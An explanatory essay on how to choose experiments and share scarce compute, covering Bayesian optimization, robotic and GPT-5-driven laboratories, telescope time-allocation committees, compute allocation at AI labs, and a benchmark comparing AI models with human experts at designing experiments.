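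Researchers are still working on the computation. *Action-BED* (2026) designs experiments for a particular task, with an objective that avoids one of the two hard averages, and *TestBED* (2026) offers an open-source toolkit. For a chemist, an hour of computing is worthwhile if it helps choose a better day-long experiment. A machine-learning team has to be stricter, because choosing the experiment and running it use the same processors. It makes no sense to spend 20 GPU-hours choosing a run that takes two, unless its result will guide much larger runs.

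### Bayesian optimization

Many laboratories don't need to understand the whole system and just want its best setting. Their usual method is Bayesian optimization, which repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the result at every untested setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results, so it is confident near tested settings and unsure far from them.
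2. Score the untested settings with an acquisition function, a formula that turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a measure of how worthwhile the experiment would be.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.

The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best one so far, counting a shortfall as zero:

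$$\text{EI} = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{s}$$

Here μ is the predicted result, s its standard deviation and f* the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

Suppose a chemist is looking for the mixture that produces the most hydrogen. The best one so far scores 70, and measurements of the same mixture vary with a standard deviation of 2. The surrogate makes these predictions for three untested mixtures:

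| Mixture | Prediction | Uncertainty (s) | Expected improvement | Expected information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the best so far | 71 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| B, between two tested regions | 68 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| C, in an unexplored corner | 55 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

A has the highest prediction, but it is unlikely to be much better than 70. B will probably be worse than A, but it has a fair chance of being far better, so expected improvement picks B. Testing C would teach the chemist the most about how mixtures behave in general, but C probably isn't any good. Another acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of s to each prediction. It picks B when the multiple is two and C when it is four.

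If the chemist tests B and measures 75, the surrogate's estimate for B rises from 68 to 74.3, and its uncertainty falls from 6 to 1.9. The estimate stays slightly below the measurement because part of the gap between 68 and 75 may be noise. Predictions for similar mixtures rise too, and the loop starts again.

A machine-learning team needs to know whether it wants to find the best setting or understand the system. If it is tuning a learning rate for one model, it wants the best setting and can ignore clearly bad ones. Fitting a scaling law requires understanding the system, so a run with a poor loss can be the most useful one.

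### Results from robots

Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, had a robot move around a laboratory and use its instruments to search for catalysts that produce hydrogen from water in light. The search had ten variables, so even three levels of each would give 59,049 possible mixtures. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments, which a Bayesian algorithm chose in batches. As with parallel compute, batches save time, but the algorithm can't use one result to choose another experiment in the same batch. The best mixtures were six times as active as the first ones. This shows that the automated loop works, but not how much of the gain came from the algorithm, because almost any search that long would have improved on its starting point.

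To measure the algorithm's contribution, a laboratory needs to compare it with a reference search that chooses experiments some other way. Adesiji and colleagues collected 63 such comparisons from 42 studies. They use two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference search needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The enhancement factor is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference search's best result after the same number of experiments.

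The median acceleration factor was 6, meaning that ten chosen experiments do as well as 60 random ones, with a range of 1.3 to 100. Sixty random experiments have an even chance of including one of the best 1.1% of settings, compared with the best 6.7% for ten. The factor tended to be higher in searches with more variables, where more random experiments are wasted.

An algorithm can need far fewer experiments without finding a much better result. In one study on designing a tough structure, the reference search tested 600 designs three times each. The algorithm found better designs with 18 times fewer experiments, but its enhancement factor, which measures the improvement in the result, was only about 1.2. Adesiji and colleagues explain that this factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median one, so even a perfect algorithm gains little when most settings already give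 decent results.

Across studies, the enhancement factor peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. Before that, the algorithm has too little data to choose well, and afterward random sampling starts to catch up.

These figures probably overstate how much the algorithms help. Only about 40% of the studies of self-driving laboratories reported any benchmark, and researchers whose algorithm did no better than chance have less reason to publish a benchmark. Most benchmarks replayed old data instead of running new experiments. They usually compared the algorithm with random sampling, which is not how an expert chemist chooses experiments.

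One of the few comparisons with experts used existing data on a chemical reaction with ten variables. Fifty chemists and 50 runs of a Bayesian optimizer each chose experiments one after another to raise the yield. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimizer was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists found. The chemists began with knowledge of chemistry that the optimizer lacked, so a team that can run only five experiments should rely on its experts or give the algorithm their knowledge to start from.

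### A-Lab and its new materials

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, started with a lot of such knowledge. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 target compounds, nearly all of which calculations predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then used X-ray diffraction to identify what had formed. For each target, models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. If none yielded more than 50% of the target, an algorithm used the failures to propose new recipes.

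The algorithm relied on the tendency of solids to react two at a time. Once A-Lab had seen which intermediate product two powders form, it could skip other recipes that would lead to the same intermediates. This cut the number of recipes worth testing by up to 80% for some targets. In 17 days, A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds, according to the corrected version of the paper. Thirty of the 36 came from the initial recipes, which were based on the literature. By choosing follow-up experiments, the algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had failed completely before.

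The original version claimed more, reporting 41 new materials from 58 targets and two more with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 materials that the original had counted as full successes. For 18 of these, the predicted diffraction pattern fitted the measured one very poorly. For 24, there was no evidence that the atoms had the orderly arrangement that would distinguish the material from a known one in which they are mixed at random.

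Chemistry World reported that Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab team replied that a person could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* (2026) that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers examined the re-analysis. It confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive on the other four. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

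The correction concedes the point about novelty but still claims that A-Lab made most of its targets, partly because the correction counts a disordered version of a target as a success. The old count still appears, for example, in the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

The dispute also matters for how the algorithm chooses experiments, because A-Lab stops working on a target once the measured yield passes 50%. If the software misreads a diffraction pattern as a success, A-Lab won't run any more experiments on that target that could correct the mistake.

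### A language model in charge of the experiments

In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a laboratory in which a language model replaced the surrogate and the acquisition function. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, describes slow iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA, salts and nutrients instead of in living cells.

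GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each holding 78 mixtures in four copies plus controls. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots filled the plates, usually incubated them for 20 hours and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Six rounds covered 29,527 different mixtures, and the whole project tested 36,000 in six months. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per liter.

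It's hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5's choices. Between rounds, people improved the reagent stocks, the DNA and the cell extract. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 also had internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, but too much had changed at once to tell which change was responsible. Smith and colleagues' comparison with the previous record also doesn't show whether Bayesian optimization would have done as well with the same number of wells.

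GPT-5 suggested more than 20 ingredients that weren't on the list, which ordinary Bayesian optimization can't do. People bought the ones that were for sale, and several ended up in the best recipes. Some of its suggestions matched ingredients that were crucial to the previous record, though it hadn't yet seen the paper reporting that record.

Having a language model grade the designs was less useful. In the first three rounds, a second model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each proposed plate. The best recipes came from plates with low scores as well as high ones, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. Only two of the 480 plates had a serious design flaw. In one of them, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells meant for the test mixtures.

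### Wrong models and noisy measurements

When an algorithm chooses its own data, a wrong model can steer it away from the experiments that would expose the error, a risk that ordinary data analysis doesn't have. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of a straight-line model, for which the most informative experiments are always at the two ends of the range. If a team assumed that loss changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the learning rate, its algorithm would test only the lowest and highest rates. With ten runs, this would cut the variance of the estimated slope to about 40% of what evenly spaced runs would give. But real loss curves dip in the middle, so the two ends might have the same poor loss, and the team would conclude that the learning rate doesn't matter.

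The search for one faulty change among eight can fail for a similar reason. Suppose training diverges only when changes 2 and 7 are both present. The run with changes 1 to 4 is stable, so the fault seems to be among 5 to 8. The run with 5 and 6 is stable, which leaves 7 and 8. The run with 7 alone is also stable, so the team blames change 8, which is harmless. If a single change had been at fault, each test would have been the most informative one available. A fourth run with only change 8 would reveal the mistake but use another 135 GPU-hours.

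A Gaussian process assumes a distance between settings over which results stay similar. If that distance is too long, the surrogate underestimates the uncertainty in regions it has never explored. If it's too short, each result gives almost no information about nearby settings, and the search becomes nearly random. Adesiji and colleagues review a method that combines surrogates with several different distances, so that the search doesn't depend on a single estimate. On two sets of laboratory data, it found the best setting in 40% fewer trials than standard ways of estimating one distance.

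Underestimating noise also leads to poorly chosen experiments. In the hydrogen example, the measurement of 75 raised the estimate for mixture B to 74.3 because the surrogate's noise was set to 2. If the true noise is 8, the estimate should rise only to 70.5. With the noise set too low, the algorithm will run its next experiments near a mixture whose high result was mostly luck.

In the first round at Ginkgo, the standard deviation across identical wells could exceed 40% of their average. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and people then changed several stock solutions that had been settling out or dispensing inaccurately. The typical variation fell to 17%. Without that fix, equally precise averages would have required more than five times as many copies of each mixture.

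Even precise measurements can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. The robots searched in plates with 384 tiny wells, but Smith and colleagues compared costs with the previous record in 2-milliliter tubes, where the mixture probably gets more oxygen. These are their six best recipes:

| Cost per gram in tubes | Protein in tubes (grams per liter) | Protein in small wells (grams per liter) |
|---|---|---|
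| $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |

Of the six finalists, the two recipes that did best in tubes had produced the least protein in the small wells. Some of the well measurements are very noisy. The six had already beaten thousands of other recipes, so the wells were still useful for ruling out bad ones, but they were a poor guide to which finalist was best, and people had to retest the finalists in tubes. A team that ranks training recipes on small models has the same problem.

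A recipe that is best for one goal may also do badly at a related one. Smith and colleagues tried one of the six recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard gel test detected only half of the proteins, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

A simple check can catch many bad models. Before each run, the program records a range that should contain the result 95% of the time. If four or more of the next 20 results fall outside their ranges, the model is almost certainly too confident, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the ranges were right. Reserving a few runs for settings the algorithm didn't choose also helps, for the same reason that the team lets a few unpromising training runs finish.

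### What machine-learning teams can borrow

Hyperparameter tuning is the closest match to what these laboratories do, because the team knows which settings it can change and has a number to optimize. If the peak at 10 to 20 experiments per variable also holds for tuning, five hyperparameters would take 50 to 100 runs. With the one-billion-parameter model, those runs would use 6,750 to 13,500 GPU-hours, or one to three weeks of the team's budget. With a 134-million-parameter model, they would use about 100 to 200 GPU-hours.

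Machine-learning teams also have advantages over chemists. They need no robots and have no samples that can spoil. They can watch a run's loss from the first minute and stop it early, as Hyperband does, while Ginkgo normally measures the protein in a plate only after 20 hours. Runs also vary widely in size, so an algorithm can score them by expected improvement or information per GPU-hour and mix many small runs with a few large ones.

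Much AI research doesn't fit the method, though, because it changes the list of settings itself. A surrogate can use the result for a learning rate of 0.001 to predict the result for 0.002, because the two values are close. There is no natural measure of how close a new kind of attention layer is to a new filter for training data, so a result for one is little help in predicting a result for the other. Self-driving laboratories have the same limit. A-Lab failed to make 11 of its target compounds because the reactions were slow, and its algorithm had no option to regrind a sample and heat it again. When people did this by hand, they made two more of the compounds.

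Language models can widen the search, as GPT-5 did with its extra ingredients. In machine learning they could go further, since an agent that proposes a new component can write the code for it instead of waiting for someone to order it. One sensible approach is to have a language model propose what to vary and Bayesian optimization choose the values. This avoids relying on the language model's numerical judgment, and the optimizer's uncertainty estimates are easier to check.

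The goal is also harder to define. The protein's cost per gram was a number everyone could agree on, even if the small wells measured it badly. A team that wants a model to reason better has no such number, so it has to use a stand-in, such as a benchmark score, which the algorithm may raise without improving the model's reasoning.

Expected information gain is still useful when there is nothing to optimize, and a team can often calculate it by hand. Suppose a new model does worse than the old one on coding problems. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that the cause is the new training data, a 30% chance that it is the learning rate, and a 20% chance that it is a bug in the evaluation code. Retraining with the old data takes 135 GPU-hours and would give 1 bit. Checking the evaluation code on the old model takes one GPU-hour and would give 0.72 bits.

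The team should check the evaluation code first. There is a 20% chance that this finds the cause and makes retraining unnecessary, so the expected total is 109 GPU-hours, compared with 135.5 if the team retrains first. The exact probabilities hardly matter when one test uses so much less compute than the other. It matters more that the list of possible causes is complete. If the real cause is a change in how the new model splits text into tokens, the team will find no bug in the evaluation code, retraining with the old data won't help, and the team will blame the learning rate by elimination. It should keep some probability for "something else" and confirm the answer with a run at the old learning rate before changing the recipe.

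## Dividing scarce machine time between projects, as telescopes and supercomputers do

An algorithm can compare two learning rates by the loss each run reaches, but it can't determine whether a laboratory should give this month's processor time to the optimizer team or the team that tests models for safety, because the two teams' work has no common measure of success. Observatories face the same problem when they divide telescope time between studies of nearby planets and distant galaxies, so they ask groups of scientists, known as time-allocation committees, to rank the requests.

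### From the call for proposals to the schedule

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) manages the science programs of the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. In August 2025 it invited proposals for Webb's fifth year of observing, and 2,930 arrived. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, describe what happened next:

1. The institute disqualified 75 proposals, for example for being too long or revealing who wrote them.
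2. Staff sorted the rest by subject and size. Outside reviewers graded requests for up to 20 hours without meeting. Panels took most requests for 20 to 130 hours, and two executive committees took the larger ones.
3. Panel members first graded proposals separately. They then met to discuss and regrade only the top 30% to 35%.
4. Each panel had a number of hours to give out, in proportion to the hours its applicants had requested. It ranked proposals down to twice that number, weighing the balance between topics and flagging projects that would duplicate each other.
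5. The institute's director received the recommendations in March 2026. Staff then began checking whether the telescope could carry out each of the 254 accepted programs as planned.
6. Observing was to start on July 1, 2026, eleven months after the call.

Under step 4, every field gains by asking for more machine time, because its share depends on how much it requests. A laboratory could easily copy this weakness by accident.

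Other facilities use variations on this process. At ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, the ranking sets priority, but the schedule also depends on the weather, the arrangement of the antennas and each partner region's share of observing time. ALMA warns applicants that a high-ranked proposal can therefore be passed over for a lower-ranked one. X-ray facilities such as the Linac Coherent Light Source, an accelerator-driven laser in California, face similar competition. According to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024), most shared facilities combine individual reviews and panel discussions with in-house checks for feasibility and duplication.

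The US Department of Energy gives out about 60% of the time on its largest supercomputers through a yearly competition called INCITE. Scientific panels judge each project's merit, and computing specialists judge whether its code is ready to use a large part of the machine. Most of the remaining time goes to projects that serve the department's own priorities or that the computing centers' directors choose.

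### Demand and supply

A facility's oversubscription is the time applicants request divided by the time available. Webb's reached 18 to 1 in autumn 2026, according to STScI's news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. Hamanowicz (2026) gives Hubble's figure in *HST Cycle 34*, and ALMA (2026) reports record demand for its telescopes.

| Telescope and deadline | Time requested | Time available | Oversubscription |
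|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, autumn 2026 | 138,460 hours | 7,700 hours | 18 |
| Webb, October 2025 | 99,782 hours | About 8,000 hours | 12 |
| ALMA, April 2026 | More than 37,000 hours | 4,300 hours | About 9 |
| Hubble, April 2026 | 20,487 orbits | About 2,700 orbits | 7.5 |

Oversubscription, like the length of a team's queue, measures how much people ask for, not how good the requests are. Requests for Webb grew by 39% in a year, and AI writing tools may be part of the reason. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz remind applicants that submitting more proposals does not raise their odds as it would in a lottery, and mention that the people who submitted the most in 2025 had none accepted. Some funders have responded to the increase in applications by using AI themselves. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that one British competition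 used AI to reject half of its applications before anyone had read them.

### Would another committee choose the same projects?

Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, studied about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile. When one reviewer put a proposal in the top quarter, another reviewer on the same panel did so about a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Two panels of six reviewers would agree on about 55% of proposals in the top quarter, but on only 33% in each middle quarter.

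Reviewers of proposals for the ALMA telescope also often disagree. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analyzes more than 20,000 proposals. In recent years, ten reviewers have each ranked a proposal against nine others, and 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank. When two reviewers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one about 56% to 57% of the time.

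Both sets of results fit a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' opinions. If each opinion is a shared judgment of merit plus an independent error, then two separate panels of n reviewers have average scores that correlate at

$$R = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two individuals. With ρ = 0.2 and bell curves for merit and error, two panels would agree this often:

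| Reviewers on each panel | Correlation between the panels | Same choices if a quarter win | Same choices if a tenth win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 34% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 44% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 54% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 61% | 48% |

When a panel accepts one in ten proposals for telescope time, a second panel would choose mostly different ones, even if the first panel was careful.

Panel members agree more after discussion. At ALMA, discussion raised their agreement on pairs of proposals to between 63% and 71%. But they had just spent days listening to each other, so this doesn't show that a separate panel would reach the same conclusions. Carpenter and Corvillón cite several studies in which separate panels reached different ones.

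### Do the winners turn out better?

Reviewers could also agree with each other and be wrong. In *The Effectiveness of the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope*, Crabtree and Bryson traced 22 papers from the late 1990s back to their proposals. Excluding one highly ranked, heavily cited study, the better-ranked proposals led to slightly fewer citations than the lower-ranked ones. Citations also varied more among the lower-ranked proposals, a few of which did far better than most of the higher-ranked ones. They wondered whether the committee was giving its best grades to safe projects.

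Their sample is much too small to settle that, and any such study has the more basic problem that an observation that never took place has no citations to count. If grades correlated at 0.5 with later impact across all proposals, the correlation among the top tenth alone would be only about 0.23, roughly the size of a chance fluctuation in a sample of 22.

Larger studies of research grants have the same gap. In one by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, quoted in *Grant peer review* on the science blog Nintil, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* cites other comparisons from the US National Institutes of Health that found a modest link or none. So reviewers probably do better than chance, but nobody has shown that they can rank good proposals correctly.

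### Hiding the applicants' names

In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute began to hide applicants' identities from Hubble's reviewers, who were already anonymous. Physics Today reports that gender bias in the awards then fell from about 5% to about 1%. According to an astronomer who oversaw time allocation for a flying observatory, panel discussions also shifted to the science, and reviewers were less tempted to help their friends.

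This was not a controlled trial, and other things changed over the same years, but ALMA's records show a similar pattern. Applicants who had submitted proposals in every round began to rank lower when ALMA stopped showing who led each team, two years before it changed how it chose reviewers. Reviewers had been either favoring familiar names or using them as evidence that a team could finish the work. If they were using names as evidence, hiding them removes useful information.

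### Review by fellow applicants

By 2019 the ALMA telescope needed 158 reviewers, each reading about 100 proposals. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) had proposed that applicants review each other's proposals instead. ALMA now requires each team to name one member to rank ten other proposals, and it can disqualify the team's own proposal if that person doesn't do so.

Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* describes a trial at ESO that found no significant difference between applicants' rankings of proposals and those of a traditional committee. At ALMA, applicants disagreed with each other about as much as panel members had before meeting, and their highest-ranked proposals covered as wide a range of topics as the panels' had. The main loss is the panel discussion, in which one reviewer can point out that another has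 misread a proposal. ALMA lets reviewers read each other's comments and change their ranks, but they changed only 6.5% of the ranks.

Some astronomers dislike the system because they worry about graduate students judging senior colleagues' work and about reviewers who want time on the same instrument. In an ALMA survey, reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews as poor, but students' reviews did about as well as senior scientists'. ALMA also drops the least favorable of each proposal's ten ranks before averaging, so a single hostile reviewer can't get a proposal rejected.

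### Drawing lots near the cutoff

If reviewers can barely tell the middle proposals apart, a facility could choose among them by lottery. Tremblay, in *The JWST Cycle 1 TAC was great, or randomize middle-ranked proposals*, argued for this after serving on a Webb panel in 2021. The panel would guarantee time to a few outstanding proposals, reject the weakest, and choose among the rest at random. On Tremblay's panel, the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by 0.10, a gap that could depend on how tired a reviewer was when presenting the case. A consultant who studied review practices for the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray synchrotron in Berkeley, also recommended a partial lottery. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, make a similar proposal for grants.

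A lottery would let weaker proposals through, and how much that matters depends on how many proposals enter the draw. Suppose a facility accepts the top 10%. If it instead guarantees time to the top 5% and draws the other winners from the next 10%, where proposals are nearly tied, the gap between the winners' average score and the overall average shrinks by only about 4%. If it draws them from everything above the bottom fifth, which is closer to Tremblay's plan, the gap shrinks by about 35%, because the draw ignores most of what the reviewers know about the middle proposals.

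Tremblay also lists the objection that applicants would need only to clear the lower bar, so they might ask for more time than they need or submit as many proposals as they could. AI makes it much easier to submit many proposals than it was in 2021, and a facility that draws lots would need to limit how many each person can submit.

### Time for large projects and for the director

STScI sets time aside for large projects before the review begins. For Hubble's 2026 competition, it reserved about 675 of the 2,700 orbits for large programs and for "Treasury" programs, which collect data for many astronomers to use. STScI's *HST Proposal Categories* says that large programs must answer questions that smaller allocations can't.

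Without a separate pool of time for large projects, a panel would have to turn down perhaps a dozen small requests to approve one large one. Ranking requests by value per hour would also often favor the small ones. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) found that Hubble's large programs led to far more papers and citations per program, but that its smallest programs produced more papers per unit of observing time. The argument for large programs is that ten short exposures of different places can't replace one very long exposure of a single place.

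The best-known example came from another kind of reserve, the share of Hubble's time, up to 10%, that STScI's director could assign personally. In 1995 the director, Robert Williams, wanted to point the telescope at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days in a row. Five years earlier, John Bahcall and colleagues had calculated that Hubble's longest exposures would reveal few galaxies that ground-based telescopes had missed. Bahcall, one of the telescope's most influential supporters, advised against the plan, and the other astronomers Williams consulted were divided. A failure would also have been embarrassing, because astronauts had repaired Hubble's flawed optics only two years before.

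Williams went ahead that December and used 150 orbits, about a twentieth of the orbits Hubble now offers in a year. The image, known as the Hubble Deep Field, showed about 3,000 galaxies, many of them very faint and distant. STScI released the data publicly within weeks, and astronomers used them to study how galaxies had changed over most of the universe's history.

A committee might have rejected the Deep Field plan simply because it averages its members' grades. If half of the reviewers give a proposal the best grade and half give it a poor one, it ranks below a safe proposal that everyone quite likes. A single decision maker can still choose the divisive proposal. But the Deep Field is famous because it worked, so it is weak evidence of how often directors' gambles succeed.

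Directors also need a reserve for events that nobody could have put in a proposal. A supernova won't wait for next year's deadline.

### What AI laboratories do

AI companies publish very little about how they divide research compute between teams, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that the company's top executives split the processors between research and products, and that the heads of research then divide their part. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said late that year that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects every month or two to decide which get compute. The two act as a time-allocation committee, although they know the applicants and can question them.

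Google Brain, a former Google AI research group, was much less centralized. David Luan, who worked there and at OpenAI, told the *Latent Space* podcast in 2024 that each researcher had a credit to use on chips, and that anyone who wanted to do a giant run had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought this was one reason Google was slow to build very large language models. Dividing compute equally protects small projects but leaves no shared reserve for large ones.

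A reserve works only if the team it is meant for can use it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. The promise had no public schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was behind.

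University researchers apply for computing time through systems closer to those that telescopes use. The US National Science Foundation and its partners launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers submit short proposals for time on government supercomputers or for cloud credits and other resources that companies donate. In ACCESS, the foundation's broader program for academic computing, larger requests require more paperwork, from little more than a project description for the smallest allocations to a full proposal and panel review for the largest.

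### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike astronomers, who can't buy a second Webb telescope, a laboratory can buy more processors. Compute therefore has a price, and a laboratory can ask whether a project is worth $10,000 as well as whether it is better than the other projects. It could also let teams trade their hours. But new data centers take time to build, so the supply of compute in any given month is nearly as fixed as a telescope's observing time.

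Training runs are also easier to stop and resume, so a laboratory can approve a tenth of a large run and decide on the rest after seeing the results. This weakens the case for judging a large project entirely in advance, though it doesn't help with projects that produce no useful results until the end.

Because results can arrive in hours or days, a laboratory doesn't need an eleven-month review process. It can review requests every week or two and correct a bad decision in the next round. It can also check how well reviewers' scores predict results, without waiting years for citations as the telescope studies did. If five people score 20 projects a week and record what each approved project achieved, the laboratory will have about 1,000 scored projects after a year.

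Secrecy makes review harder. Webb's committee had more than 500 outside panelists, but a company can't show its plans to outside experts, so its reviewers are colleagues who may want the same processors and can often guess whose proposal they are reading. Secrecy also wastes machine time, because rival laboratories may run the same failed experiment several times without knowing it. No committee can turn down these duplicates, as Webb's panels can when two proposals would produce the same result.

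### Rules a laboratory could adopt

Suppose a laboratory pays $100 an hour for each person's time and $2 for each GPU-hour. If five people each spend 20 minutes reviewing a request for machine time, the review costs as much as 83 GPU-hours. That is 62% of the cost of a run that uses 135 GPU-hours but only 0.6% of the cost of one that uses 13,500, so small experiments should skip the review.

Five reviewers is a reasonable number for large requests. If reviewers agree as weakly as astronomers do, averaging five scores instead of using one increases the winners' expected margin of merit over an average project by about two-thirds. Going from five reviewers to ten increases it by only another 13%.

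| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Give each team a basic allowance, and review only requests above 1,000 GPU-hours. | Teams will run some weak experiments, and may split large requests to avoid review. |
| Set separate pools for small and large projects, and don't base them on how much people request. | The last project funded in one pool may be worse than the first one rejected in another. |
| Before any review, run the code for a few minutes at the size requested. | Applicants do work on projects that the reviewers then reject. |
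| Have five people score each large request separately, without names, before anyone discusses it. | Reviewers lose evidence about who finishes projects, and each request takes 100 minutes of their time. |
| Discuss only requests near the cutoff or with widely different scores. | A shared mistake about a clear winner or loser goes unnoticed. |
| Draw lots among near-ties, with a limit on entries for each team. | The winners' average score falls slightly, and the losers may resent it. |
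| Release the compute for large runs in installments. | Slow starters may lose their funding, and processors may sit idle during each decision. |
| Take back hours that a team doesn't use. | Teams may fill the last days with pointless runs. |
| Let one person assign 5% to 10% of the compute without approval, and publish the choices and results internally. | That person may favor friends or pet ideas, and most of the gambles may fail. |
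| Keep every score and result, including failures, where all teams can search them. | Researchers have to write up failed runs, and a leak would reveal more to rivals. |

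## Comparing AI models with human experts at designing experiments

Once a project has its GPU-hours, someone has to decide what to run first, what to conclude from the result and what to run next. If an AI model makes these decisions better than an experienced researcher, the laboratory learns more from the same processors. *TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research released in October 2026, directly compares people and AI models on these decisions. Both get the same problem, chip and coding agent, so they differ only in the experiments they choose.

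### The tasks and the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch so that no solutions exist online. The tasks include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. The eight tasks are secret, but the paper prints an extra one that the benchmark doesn't use. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, and both languages count equally toward the score. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Mandarin pages and how often to repeat the Zulu ones. One training run takes about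 seven minutes on an H100 at 25% utilization, by the six-operations rule.

The researcher being tested, either a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the agent, and another checks that the agent's reports contain no advice. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, and time spent thinking doesn't count toward the GPU limit. The researcher sees a validation score after each experiment, but the final result is a score on hidden test data.

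The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is a higher bar than a typical expert's attempt. The 20 models made six attempts at each task, and their results were averaged. However, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although researchers in a laboratory can.

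### The compute multiplier

The benchmark's main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{GPU-hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so s is the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours, and the model passes the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, regardless of what the model achieves in its remaining 20 hours. For a weaker model, the multiplier depends on how soon the expert passed the model's final score. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed only about 7% of the 40 hours, or less than three hours, to match its final score.

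*TasteVal* also compares final scores without regard to time, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
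| Best human expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
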